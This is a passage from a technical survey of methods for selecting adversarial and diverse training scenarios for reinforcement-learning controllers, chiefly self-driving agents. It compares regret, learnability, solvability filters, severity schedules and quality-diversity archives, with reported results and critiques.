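Here s₀ is the starting state. For an unavoidable crash, R_max is −50, V soon converges to −50, and the score falls to zero. The wet cut-in also scores zero for a bold driver that has never survived it, because R_max and V are both −44, but its true regret is 89. If the driver survives once, perhaps by chance, R_max jumps to 45 and replay brings the scenario back. The estimate therefore depends on the controller happening to find a solution.

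PAIRED's antagonist can find solutions that the protagonist has missed, but relying on an antagonist caused problems in a car-racing game. Jiang and colleagues trained drivers for five million steps on generated tracks and tested them on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits. PAIRED's teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and these became simpler as training went on. The protagonist drove badly even on easy tracks. Adding replay to PAIRED helped a great deal, but the result was still worse than domain randomisation.

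Robust PLR did best of these methods on the circuits. It beat the original PLR while training on half as much data, and its drivers tended to have higher minimum returns. In a maze game, both versions of PLR did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. Random proposals with good selection therefore beat a learned generator in both games. Jiang and colleagues expect random search to work less well where scenarios have many more dimensions, as they do in traffic.

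### Rare ice and misplaced caution

Selecting by regret can still mislead the controller about how common a danger is. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ice that a driver can't see in advance. Icy roads are solvable and hard, so a regret-based program selects them often. The driver learns to assume ice everywhere and goes slowly in fair weather. The motorway example has the same problem if the driver can't see a cut-in coming. Caution is better on average once wet cut-ins exceed 6.3 per cent of episodes, and a selection rule can easily push them above that.

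Drawing ice at its real frequency would remove the bias, but the driver would then hardly ever practise on it. A method called SAMPLR keeps the selected episodes and corrects what the driver learns from them. At each step, it calculates how likely ice is, given its real frequency and everything the driver has observed so far. It draws a road state from those probabilities, simulates the driver's action from there, and trains the driver on the outcome. The driver therefore still learns from ice after feeling the wheels slip, but learns mostly from dry road when it has seen no sign of ice. SAMPLR requires the real frequencies and a simulator that it can reset to any state.

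### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues (2024) score scenarios by learnability instead:

learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the current controller succeeds. This is half the chance that two runs of the scenario end differently. If all runs end the same way, comparing them can't show which actions were better. The table compares learnability with the failure probability, 1 − p, for a pool of four scenarios.

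| Success probability p | 1 − p | Share of training | p(1 − p) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 38% | 0.09 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 21% | 0.25 | 74% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting scenarios by failure rate gives the most training to those the controller never solves. Selecting by learnability excludes these scenarios and concentrates training on those the controller solves half the time.

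The score doesn't require an estimate of the best achievable return, but it can't distinguish an impossible scenario from one that is too hard for now, because both have p = 0. The controller won't train on a solvable scenario with p = 0 until practice on other scenarios raises p above zero. The program must also keep testing the scenario to detect the change, and a few tests may not be enough. A scenario with p = 0.1 produces ten failures in a row 35 per cent of the time.

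Learnability also doesn't separate skill from luck. If invisible ice makes the controller fail half the time whatever it does, p stays at 0.5 and the score stays at its maximum.

Learnability is closely related to the regret estimates. Suppose a success returns 45, a failure returns −44, and the value function correctly predicts the average return. A success, which happens with probability p, then exceeds the prediction by 89(1 − p), so the average positive surprise at the start of the episode is 89p(1 − p), which is 89 times the learnability, p(1 − p). Once the controller has succeeded at least once, the score based on the best past return is 89(1 − p), which equals the true regret if some controller always succeeds. The two estimates therefore differ widely on a scenario that the controller has solved only rarely, where the first is close to 0 and the second is close to 89.

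### AlignADV's solvability constraint

AlignADV, the driving method of Mei and colleagues, keeps severity as the goal but restricts the adversary to solvable scenarios:

minimise J(π, s) over s, subject to max over π′ of J(π′, s) ≥ δ

Here δ is the lowest return that counts as safe. No program can check every controller π′, so AlignADV checks one hand-written expert driver instead. The expert has access to the exact future path of every other vehicle. It brakes hard when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates away from a threat behind if the road ahead is clear.

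The method first retrains the traffic model that proposes the opponents' paths:

1. The original model proposes 32 opponent paths in a recorded scene, and the expert drives against each.
2. The program labels a path solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85 per cent of its route.
3. It pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones from the same scene and skips scenes where every path is solvable. If none is, it prefers the path that lets the expert get further.
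4. It makes the preferred path in each pair more probable, using the same preference loss as ADV-0.

ADV-0's pairs train its model to generate damaging paths, whereas these pairs train the model to generate paths the driver can escape. CAT's collision score is then used to select the attack from the retrained model's proposals, so the danger comes from the selection step.

Retraining cut unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, or from 4 per cent of the total to 0.1 per cent. The smallest time to collision still averaged about 0.58 seconds, so the remaining attacks came just as close. CAT's score favours paths that lead to a crash, so unsolvable paths were probably more than 4 per cent of the attacks it would have chosen from the original model.

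#### Predicting success before simulation

AlignADV also chooses which scene to train on next. Running the current driver through the whole library would take a lot of computation, so a neural network predicts the driver's chance of success in each scene. One input is a "behavioral fingerprint", the steering and acceleration the driver chooses in 149 standard situations. For each of 20 moments from an earlier run of the scene, the network also receives the action the current driver would take and several estimates of that action's value. Some estimates come from the driver itself and others from two drivers trained in advance.

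The predictions were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the best simple rule. In the tenth of cases that the network rated most likely to end in failure, the driver failed 88.5 per cent of the time. The fingerprint contributed little, since leaving it out lowered that figure only to 87.4 per cent.

The program draws each scene with probability proportional to 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the predicted probability of success, and updates the predictions every 25,000 training steps. This favours difficult scenes less strongly than hard selection does. When the average predicted success is 75 per cent, a scene with a predicted success of zero comes up four times as often as under uniform sampling.

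The rule favours scenes that the driver never solves, which learnability would exclude. Favouring them makes sense only if nearly all of them are solvable, in which case 1 − p is the regret for a success-or-failure reward. With the original traffic model, the rule could waste much of the training on unsolvable scenes. If 4 per cent of scenes were unsolvable and the driver solved 80 per cent of the rest, the unsolvable ones would take up 17 per cent of the training.

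#### Generation and sampling tested separately

The experiments used the TD3 learning algorithm, with 382 Waymo scenes for training and 98 for testing. The last two columns give the number of training steps before the crash rate fell below 16 per cent on recorded traffic and below 36 per cent under attack.

| Attacks and choice of scene | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, under attack | Steps to 16% | Steps to 36% |
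|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, random scenes | 16.0% | 35.8% | 950,000 | 950,000 |
| Solvable, random scenes | 14.8% | 33.3% | 693,000 | 895,000 |
| Solvable, by fixed difficulty | 14.7% | 35.5% | 876,000 | 950,000 |
| Solvable, by past performance | 14.9% | 35.0% | 913,000 | 785,000 |
| Solvable, by predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,000 | 656,000 |

On recorded traffic, the solvable attacks alone cut training steps by 27.1 per cent, and adding the predictive sampler raised this to 40.6 per cent. Under attack, the reduction was 5.8 per cent without the sampler and 30.9 per cent with it, so the sampler accounted for most of the gain there. No run paired the sampler with CAT's original attacks, so the results don't show how much the sampler depends on the attacks being solvable.

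The 40.6 per cent saving depends on the chosen target. CAT's final crash rate was 15.95 per cent, so it only just reached the 16 per cent target near the end of training, and a target of 17 per cent might have given a much smaller saving. The full method saved 32 per cent of the training steps needed to reach an average route completion of 75 per cent, and the solvable attacks alone saved 30 per cent.

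The step counts also exclude the preparation. Labelling 32 paths in each of the 382 training scenes takes 12,224 expert runs, or up to about a million simulator steps, which is as many as a whole training run. The predictor needs further runs by drivers saved at different stages of training. A designer who trains many drivers could reuse this preparation for all of them.

The final crash rates are firmer evidence for the sampler. It lowered the crash rate on recorded traffic by 3 percentage points, somewhat more than the spread between runs. Choosing scenes by fixed difficulty or past performance did no better than choosing at random, and did slightly worse under attack. The sampler's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing scenes based on what the current driver can do.

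### Raising severity during training

A simpler way to avoid overwhelming a new controller is to start with mild attacks and strengthen them on a fixed schedule. SAGE, from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025), does this by adjusting the attacks' intensity and frequency.

Intensity comes from blending two traffic models. Both start from the same network, but one trains mainly to cause danger and the other mainly to drive realistically. SAGE averages their parameters:

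θ = (1 − λ) θ_realistic + λ θ_dangerous

Raising λ makes the opponent more aggressive without further training. Against a driver trained by reinforcement learning on recorded traffic, attacks caused collisions in 11 per cent of scenes at the mildest setting, 14 per cent at the middle one and 28 per cent at the strongest. During training, the weight on danger rises from 0.5 to 1, and by the halfway point the share of episodes that contain an attack has risen from 10 to 90 per cent.

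The next table compares drivers trained with SAGE and with other attacks. Speeds are relative to the driver trained on recorded traffic.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed | Speed | Crashes, CAT attacks | Crashes, rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23% | 72% | 100% | 45% | 46% |
| Hand-written rule | 13% | 63% | 66% | 35% | 29% |
| CAT | 18% | 67% | 80% | 30% | 39% |
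| SAGE | 16% | 77% | 103% | 31% | 33% |

Drivers trained against the hand-written rule crashed least in ordinary traffic, but they drove a third more slowly and completed less of the route. Mei and colleagues warn about this excessive caution. Drivers trained against SAGE stayed fast. On attacks from each of the other two generators, the drivers trained against that generator did best, and SAGE's came a close second.

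SAGE's opponents also drive more realistically than CAT's, and none of the reported comparisons separates the effect of this realism from that of the schedule. ADV-0's experiments can't isolate the schedule's effect either, because every adversarial method in them followed the same schedule. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also strengthens its attacks from round to round. Its driver's failure rate fell by 30 to 37.5 per cent on scenes held out from tuning, but the paper does not compare the rising schedule with a constant one.

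SAGE strengthens its attacks on a fixed schedule, even if the driver has stopped improving. QARL, the curriculum that gradually makes its adversary more rational, avoids this by waiting until the controller's return is high enough before each increase.

### Searching for the best sequence

Selecting scenarios by regret, learnability or a severity schedule relies on a guess about what will help the controller. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly by training on many different mixtures of scenarios and keeping the mixtures that produced the best drivers.

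Ye and colleagues ran their search for 12 generations with ten candidates in each. A candidate consisted of a driver and the mixture of traffic it trained on, described by settings such as density, speeds and gaps between cars. Each driver trained for 25,000 steps on its own mixture and then took a driving test on 100 separate scenes. The best candidates passed on their trained drivers and their traffic settings, which were sometimes combined or altered at random. They then averaged the successful mixtures into a fixed schedule of six stages that others can reuse.

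The schedule did not get steadily harder or more dangerous. It began with dense traffic and short gaps, moved to smooth driving with wide gaps, and then used fast, dense traffic between 75,000 and 150,000 steps. Quiet roads with complicated edges came next. The last 50,000 steps used calm, well-spaced traffic, whereas SAGE's schedule ends with its strongest attacks.

Over five runs, drivers trained on the six stages scored 82.7 out of 100, compared with 80.1 for CAT, 79.8 for an easy-to-hard curriculum and 78.6 for recorded traffic. On Waymo scenes, they crashed in 13.2 per cent of tests, compared with 16.2 per cent for CAT. On scenes from a second dataset, nuScenes, they crashed slightly more often than CAT's drivers (21.9 per cent compared with 20.0 per cent) but left the road half as often.

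The mixtures themselves may have been better, so these results don't show that the order of the stages matters. Running the same six stages in a different order would test this. When Ye and colleagues replaced the search with random mixtures, the score fell from 84.0 to 71.8, but random mixtures were a weak comparison because even ordinary recorded traffic scored higher. The search took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as one run of the finished schedule.

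### Could dropping hard cases hide real dangers?

Real drivers meet crashes that they can't avoid, and a designer who removes every such case might never learn how the controller behaves in one. Whether training on these cases helps depends on the reward, although the usual view is that it wouldn't help because no action leads to success. The motorway reward subtracts fifty points for any collision, so braking from 30 to 10 metres per second before impact doesn't raise the return. If the penalty grew with impact speed, it would, and the controller could learn to brake from the same scenario.

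Whether a scenario is solvable also depends on when it starts. A crash that is unavoidable from half a metre away may have been avoidable five seconds earlier by leaving a larger gap, so starting the episode earlier could make the scenario solvable.

A more serious problem is that AlignADV's filter removes scenarios its expert can't solve. The expert steers along its lane and responds to danger only by braking or accelerating, so the filter rejects a scenario that a driver could survive only by swerving. It also rejects a scenario in which the expert stops safely at a blocked road before completing 85 per cent of the route. The drop from 606 unsolvable paths to 20 relies on the same expert that supplied the training labels, so it can't reveal these mistakes.

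The expert can also cause the opposite error, letting scenarios through the filter that a controller with ordinary sensors can't solve. Because the expert has access to every vehicle's future path, it may brake for a car that the controller can't yet detect. The sampler then selects these scenarios more often because the controller keeps failing.

Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the single expert with a group of more advanced ones. If the program accepts every scenario that at least one of them solves, a larger group will recover more of the dangerous scenarios that the program wrongly rejected. But it won't remove scenarios that only a driver with perfect foresight could survive. To remove those, the experts would have to work from the same sensor readings as the controller.

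## Keeping different kinds of failure in the training set

Severity, rank, regret and learnability each reduce a scenario to one number. That number can't be used to tell whether two scenarios are versions of the same crash, so selecting by it can fill the training set with near-copies of one failure and leave out others. One remedy is to group candidates by kind of failure before choosing among them.

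### Choosing a group first

In the pool of five scenarios, A and B (returns 0.10 and 0.15) are the same kind of crash, while C (0.20), D (0.60) and E (0.90) are each a different kind. Suppose the program scores each group by its worst member, picks a group by softmax at τ = 0.1, and trains on that worst member. The group containing A and B has weight exp(−1), or 0.368, and C has weight exp(−2), or 0.135. D and E together add less than 0.003. C's share is 0.135/0.506, or 27 per cent, up from 19 per cent when softmax chose among single scenarios.

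| Rule | A and B | C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over scenarios | 81% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Softmax over groups | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Over scenarios, with three more copies of A | 92% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Over groups, with three more copies of A | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |

Grouping still favours the more severe kind of failure, but extra copies no longer change the shares. The drawback is that if the pool has many copies of a crash because it is common in real traffic, grouping discards that information. A group with more copies also keeps some advantage when the scores are noisy. If each estimate has an error with standard deviation 0.05, the lowest of four equal candidates looks about 0.05 worse than it is, which raises the group's weight about 1.7 times at this temperature.

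Grouping scenarios badly can be worse than not grouping them at all. Suppose the designer groups them by the colour of the other car, and A and C both involve a red one. The controller then never trains on C, because A is the worst scenario in their group. A and B, now in separate groups, make up 99.6 per cent of the training.

When a program picks the top-scoring tasks, its choices crowd together more as the pool grows. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this a "concentration issue" in *Fast and Robust*. Their method adds a term that rewards variety within the chosen batch, which lets it choose from pools 64 times the batch size. ADV-0 sets a minimum distance between paths, but only for the pairs used to retrain its traffic model.

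### Storing the worst scenario in each cell

Quality-diversity methods build the groups into the search. The designer picks a few features and divides each into intervals, which gives a grid of cells called an archive. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the basic algorithm, MAP-Elites. Applied to adversarial scenarios, it works as follows:

1. Put some random scenarios in the archive.
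2. Pick a stored scenario at random and alter it slightly.
3. Run the controller in the new scenario and use the features to find its cell.
4. Store the new scenario if the cell is empty or if it is more severe than the one already there.

A failure therefore competes only with others in its own cell.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with selecting for severity alone. The researchers further trained three large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's movements. The training scenes came from random changes to the default scene, a search for high failure rates alone, or an archive method called Q-DEG. Each search had 3,200 runs. The table shows success rates on the ordinary tasks and on difficult random scenes held out from training.

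| Network and test | No further training | Random scenes | Severity only | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, ordinary | 96.8% | 68.6% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| π0-FAST, random | 29.2% | 39.4% | 37.8% | 48.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary | 96.2% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, random | 56.3% | 82.3% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| π0.5, ordinary | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| π0.5, random | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |

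On random scenes, which neither search had produced, training with Q-DEG beat training with the severity-only search by 5 to 11 points in every comparison. It also caused less forgetting of the ordinary tasks. But OpenVLA-OFT did better after training on random scenes than after training with Q-DEG. When π0.5 was tested on scenes from the severity-only search, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time after training with that search and 58 per cent after training with Q-DEG. Q-DEG also found more usable training scenes for π0.5, so variety may not explain the whole gain. The reported success rates don't include any measure of the spread between training runs.

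Q-DEG varies 25 quantities, including object positions, lighting, colours and camera angle, and runs the controller four times in each scene. Severity is the share of runs that fail, except that a scene where all four fail scores zero, because the controller later trains by imitating its own successful runs. Q-DEG then assigns each scene to a cell in a 100 × 100 grid. It records the activity in one of the controller's last layers at the start of each run and compresses the average to two numbers, which give the scene's position in the grid.

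Each cell also has a threshold t, which starts at zero. A scene with failure rate f earns the search a score of f − t, and the threshold then rises:

t ← 0.9t + 0.1 × max(f, t)

The first scene in a cell with f = 0.75 scores 0.75. After ten such scenes, t is 0.49, so the next one scores 0.26. The falling score steers the search towards cells where it has found fewer failures.

Choosing varied scenes without regard to difficulty was much less useful. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes uniformly from the full ranges, the scenes were diverse but often impossible for the controller. In 3,200 runs, this method yielded no scenes that π0-FAST solved only some of the time, and only about 29 for OpenVLA-OFT.

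Archives have also improved walking robots. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025), Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park continued training two simulated robots on a mixture of hand-made terrain and terrain from an archive. On difficult random terrain, the two-legged robot failed in 1.0 per cent of runs, compared with 1.8 per cent when random terrain replaced the archive in the mixture. For the four-legged robot, the rates were 2.4 and 4.6 per cent. They did not train a controller on terrain chosen for difficulty alone, so the gain may come from harder terrain as much as from variety.

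Here the researchers chose the features by hand. Five of them are the shares of the robot's total penalty that come from errors in forward speed, errors in sideways speed, errors in turning, hard footfalls, and stumbles. A terrain that doubles every penalty stays in the same cell, so the grid sorts terrains by kind of failure rather than severity. For the two-legged robot, a sixth feature records whether its pelvis hits the ground. The search revealed an unexpected tendency for the robot to veer to one side on platforms of a particular width.

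With such features, a tiny change in the starting position can alter how the robot fails and so move the terrain to another cell. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues therefore tested each terrain 20 times and lowered the scores of terrains with inconsistent results.

### Adversaries that push each other apart

RAP does nothing to keep its adversaries different from one another, but Active Domain Randomization, by Mehta and colleagues, adds a force that pushes them apart. In a simulated moon landing, this method trained controllers that could land with weak engines, while controllers trained with uniform sampling could not. On two real robot arms, over 125 attempts in each setting, its controllers did about as well as uniformly trained ones or better, and more consistently.

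The method trains 10 or 15 small adversary networks, each of which proposes simulator settings. An adversary's reward is high when a second network, the discriminator, can tell from the controller's behaviour that it is not in the default simulator. Each adversary's parameters φ_i follow the rule

φ_i ← φ_i + (ε/N) × sum over j of [k_ij g_j + α (2/h)(φ_i − φ_j) k_ij]

where k_ij = exp(−|φ_i − φ_j|²/h) measures how similar adversaries i and j are, g_j is the direction that raises adversary j's reward, N is the number of adversaries, and ε is the step size. The first term moves similar adversaries towards higher reward together. The second points from φ_j to φ_i, so it pushes them apart, with a strength that α controls and a range set by h.

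The rule compares the adversaries' parameters, not the scenarios they propose. Two networks with very different parameters can propose the same engine strength, and the rule would still count them as different. The method also restarts each adversary's proposals from random settings every 50 steps, which adds variety. Mehta and colleagues did not report a version without repulsion, so it is unknown how much repulsion contributes to the benefit.

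Repulsion also did not stop the adversaries from collapsing onto unsolvable settings. When the allowed engine strengths went down to 6, the adversaries concentrated on values below about 8, where a safe landing is almost impossible, and the controllers learned badly. Raising the lower limit to 8 fixed the problem.

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of update to simulated scenes. After a real robot fails, the program generates many scenes with the same relations between objects, such as several items inside a box, and uses them to retrain a model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. Applying the repulsion directly to the scenes removes one source of false variety, but it can still spread objects out in ways that make no difference to the task.

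### Rewards for novelty

An adversary can also be rewarded for reaching situations it has rarely visited. *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used such a reward in a method called VCAT to train drivers at three simulated junctions. Under attacks from a different generator, these drivers crashed in 4.0, 5.3 and 6.4 per cent of runs, compared with 82.0, 16.4 and 13.7 per cent for drivers trained against an ordinary learned adversary. The second junction gives the fairest comparison, because the ordinary adversary had failed to learn effective attacks at the other two.

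VCAT measures novelty with two networks, R and P:

novelty = |P(z) − R(z)|²

The network R has fixed random parameters, and the network P learns to predict R's output. P's error is small for situations like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. The input z comes from the last hidden layer of a third network, which estimates the driver's future reward. Differences that don't affect that estimate, such as the colour of a car, should therefore add little to the error.

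This is a sensible way to choose the features, but it depends on a reward that Cai and colleagues had to guess because they treat the driver as a black box. The network may also represent two dangers similarly if they have the same expected reward, even if one calls for braking and the other for swerving.

Removing the novelty reward reduced the share of runs in which the adversary caused a crash from 83 to 22 per cent at one junction, from 24 to 7 per cent at another, and from 46 to 4 per cent at the third. Cai and colleagues did not train drivers against the adversary without this reward, so their results show that novelty helps the adversary find failures, but not that training on varied failures makes a better driver.

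The adversary also stops earning extra reward for the novelty of a situation once P has learned to predict it, even if the driver still crashes there. VCAT freezes the adversary before training the driver, so the driver practises only against the attacks that the final adversary still uses, not those it tried and abandoned earlier.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*, tie novelty to what a scenario generator has already learned. They direct the search by

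risk − γ × (the generator's probability density for the scenario)

As the generator learns one kind of failure, it assigns those scenarios a higher density, which lowers their score and moves the search to other kinds. In a toy problem with four separate kinds of failure, a search guided by risk alone got stuck on one, while a search guided by this score found all four. Ding and colleagues used the scenarios to test drivers, not to train them.

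### Sampling failures in proportion to their probability

RADIUM (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) draws many failures from a probability distribution and retrains the controller on them. For a camera-guided car in a highway task, the failure rate fell from 4.4 to 0.6 per cent over 1,000 simulated trials. On a real car at one-tenth scale, it fell from 25 per cent (5 of 20 trials) to 5 per cent (1 of 20). With so few trials, a drop at least this large would occur about 9 per cent of the time even if the two controllers were equally safe.

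In terms of returns, RADIUM gives scenario s a weight of

p(s) × exp(−w[J(π, s) − v]₊)

Here p is the prior, v is the return below which a run counts as a failure, and w rises from 0 to nearly 1 during training. The bracket leaves positive numbers unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range from −1 to 0. A failure therefore gets at most e (about 2.7) times the weight of one exactly at the threshold, apart from differences in p. Softmax has no such cap, so a single run with a very low return can receive almost all the weight.

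The program samples from this distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It moves a scenario by a small random step, plus a step towards higher weight if the simulator can supply gradients. It then rejects some of the moves that lower the weight. In the long run, the chain visits scenarios in proportion to their weights. The chain has trouble crossing the safe region between two kinds of failure, so w starts at zero, where the chain samples ordinary scenarios, and rises slowly.

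Each round of RADIUM samples controllers that stay close to the original and do well on the current failures, then samples new failures against those controllers. In simulated problems without cameras, this gave lower failure rates than gradient training against the most severe scenario or against a fixed random set. But RADIUM also keeps several candidate controllers and adds noise to their training, so variety among the scenarios may not be the only cause. Part of the improvement may also come from caution, since in the highway task, where the car was supposed to overtake two others, the retrained controller avoided the risky manoeuvre.

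RADIUM doesn't measure how different two failures are. The designer can influence the variety of failures only through the prior and the choice of what to vary. If the prior includes details that don't matter for control, the samples will differ in those details. A rare kind of failure may not appear, since most experiments kept only five or ten scenarios at a time. A kind of failure that makes up 1 per cent of the distribution would be missing from ten independent draws 90 per cent of the time.

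### Making other drivers uncertain

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) looks for scenarios in which the controller's uncertainty is high. A single network drives every car. In each episode, half the cars drive as usual, and the other half also earn a reward for increasing their neighbours' uncertainty. The table compares this method with ordinary self-play after training on Waymo scenes. "Success" means reaching the goal without a collision.

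| Test scenes | Success, ordinary | Success, uncertainty-driven | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, uncertainty-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.3% | 99.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| nuPlan | 98.0% | 99.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.0% | 82.4% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

The gains were on the two unfamiliar datasets and came from reaching the goal more often, with little change in collisions. The two columns must count collisions differently, because a driver that collides in 9.5 per cent of nuPlan runs can't complete 99.1 per cent of the same runs without a collision.

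Like ActivePLR, the program measures uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network, here in five separate passes. It adds the spread of the five value estimates to a measure of how much the five recommended actions disagree. A probing car's reward at time t is the average of

U_j(t) − U_j(t − 1)

over its three nearest neighbours j, where U_j is the uncertainty of neighbour j. Rewarding the change, not the level, stops a car from earning points by driving up to a neighbour that is already confused. The probing starts only after half of the training, and omitting this delay lowered the Waymo success rate to 98.8 per cent.

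The designer doesn't have to choose any features, but uncertainty doesn't really measure difference. The reward lets all the probing cars use the same trick until the others learn to handle it, so any variety builds up over time. The method also wouldn't target a mistake that the network makes confidently. Still, uncertainty predicted danger well. The most uncertain tenth of cars failed 15.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for the least uncertain tenth.

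As evidence of variety, Marvi and colleagues report that the network's internal states covered 36 per cent of a grid, compared with 19 per cent for ordinary self-play. This suggests a wider range of responses, but the grid doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure.

### Differences that don't matter

A distance measure is most useful when it separates scenarios that call for different actions. *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels* (2022) compares two game levels by having a planning program solve both. The distance is the number of changes needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Two levels that differ only in the color of their walls have a distance of zero. However, the measure can still count differences that have no effect, such as an extra step into a wall.

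The choice of distance measure matters most for rules that select directly for distance. *Generalization through Diversity* (2023) adds the new level that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in PLR's store. If the distance depended on colour, this rule would collect the same driving scene in many colours. The method can also combine distance with regret, which would help exclude scenes that are unusual but useless for training.

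Using the controller's own internal activity, as Q-DEG does, may not avoid this choice, because that activity comes from camera images at the start of a run. Two scenes with different lighting may land in different cells even if the arm fails in the same way. The two numbers that locate a cell also capture only about half of the variation in the activity, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rest may include information relevant to the task.

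Hand-picked features have the opposite problem, because they can separate only the differences the designer thought of. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (2024) assumes that its features match the variety the controller will meet after training. If a driving archive recorded speed and distance but not the direction of the threat, a mild failure from the left and a severe one from the right could share a cell, and the archive would discard the milder one.

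### Fewer episodes for each kind of failure

When the number of episodes is fixed, training on more kinds of failure leaves fewer episodes for each. With 10,000 episodes, hard selection could use all of them on one kind of crash, while an equal split among four kinds gives each 2,500. In the grouped softmax example, C gains about 800 episodes and the first kind loses about as many. If the first kind is both more severe and more common, the loss may outweigh the gain.

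The search also takes computation, and the amount needed grows quickly with the number of features. Five features with ten intervals each give 100,000 cells, and adding an irrelevant sixth would raise that to a million. Building the terrain archive took about four million episodes, or eight hours on two graphics cards, and filled 930 cells. Q-DEG's 3,200 runs can test only 800 scenes at four runs each, so at least 92 per cent of its 10,000 cells must stay empty. With so few scenes per cell, an archive does little to identify the worst scene of each kind.

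Giving each kind of failure a smaller share of practice does less harm when they all need the same response. Learning to brake earlier helps with a cut-in from either side, so practice on one side carries over to the other. But in the wind example, practice at leaning north makes the robot worse in a south wind, so training on both winds lowers its return in each, compared with training on that wind alone.
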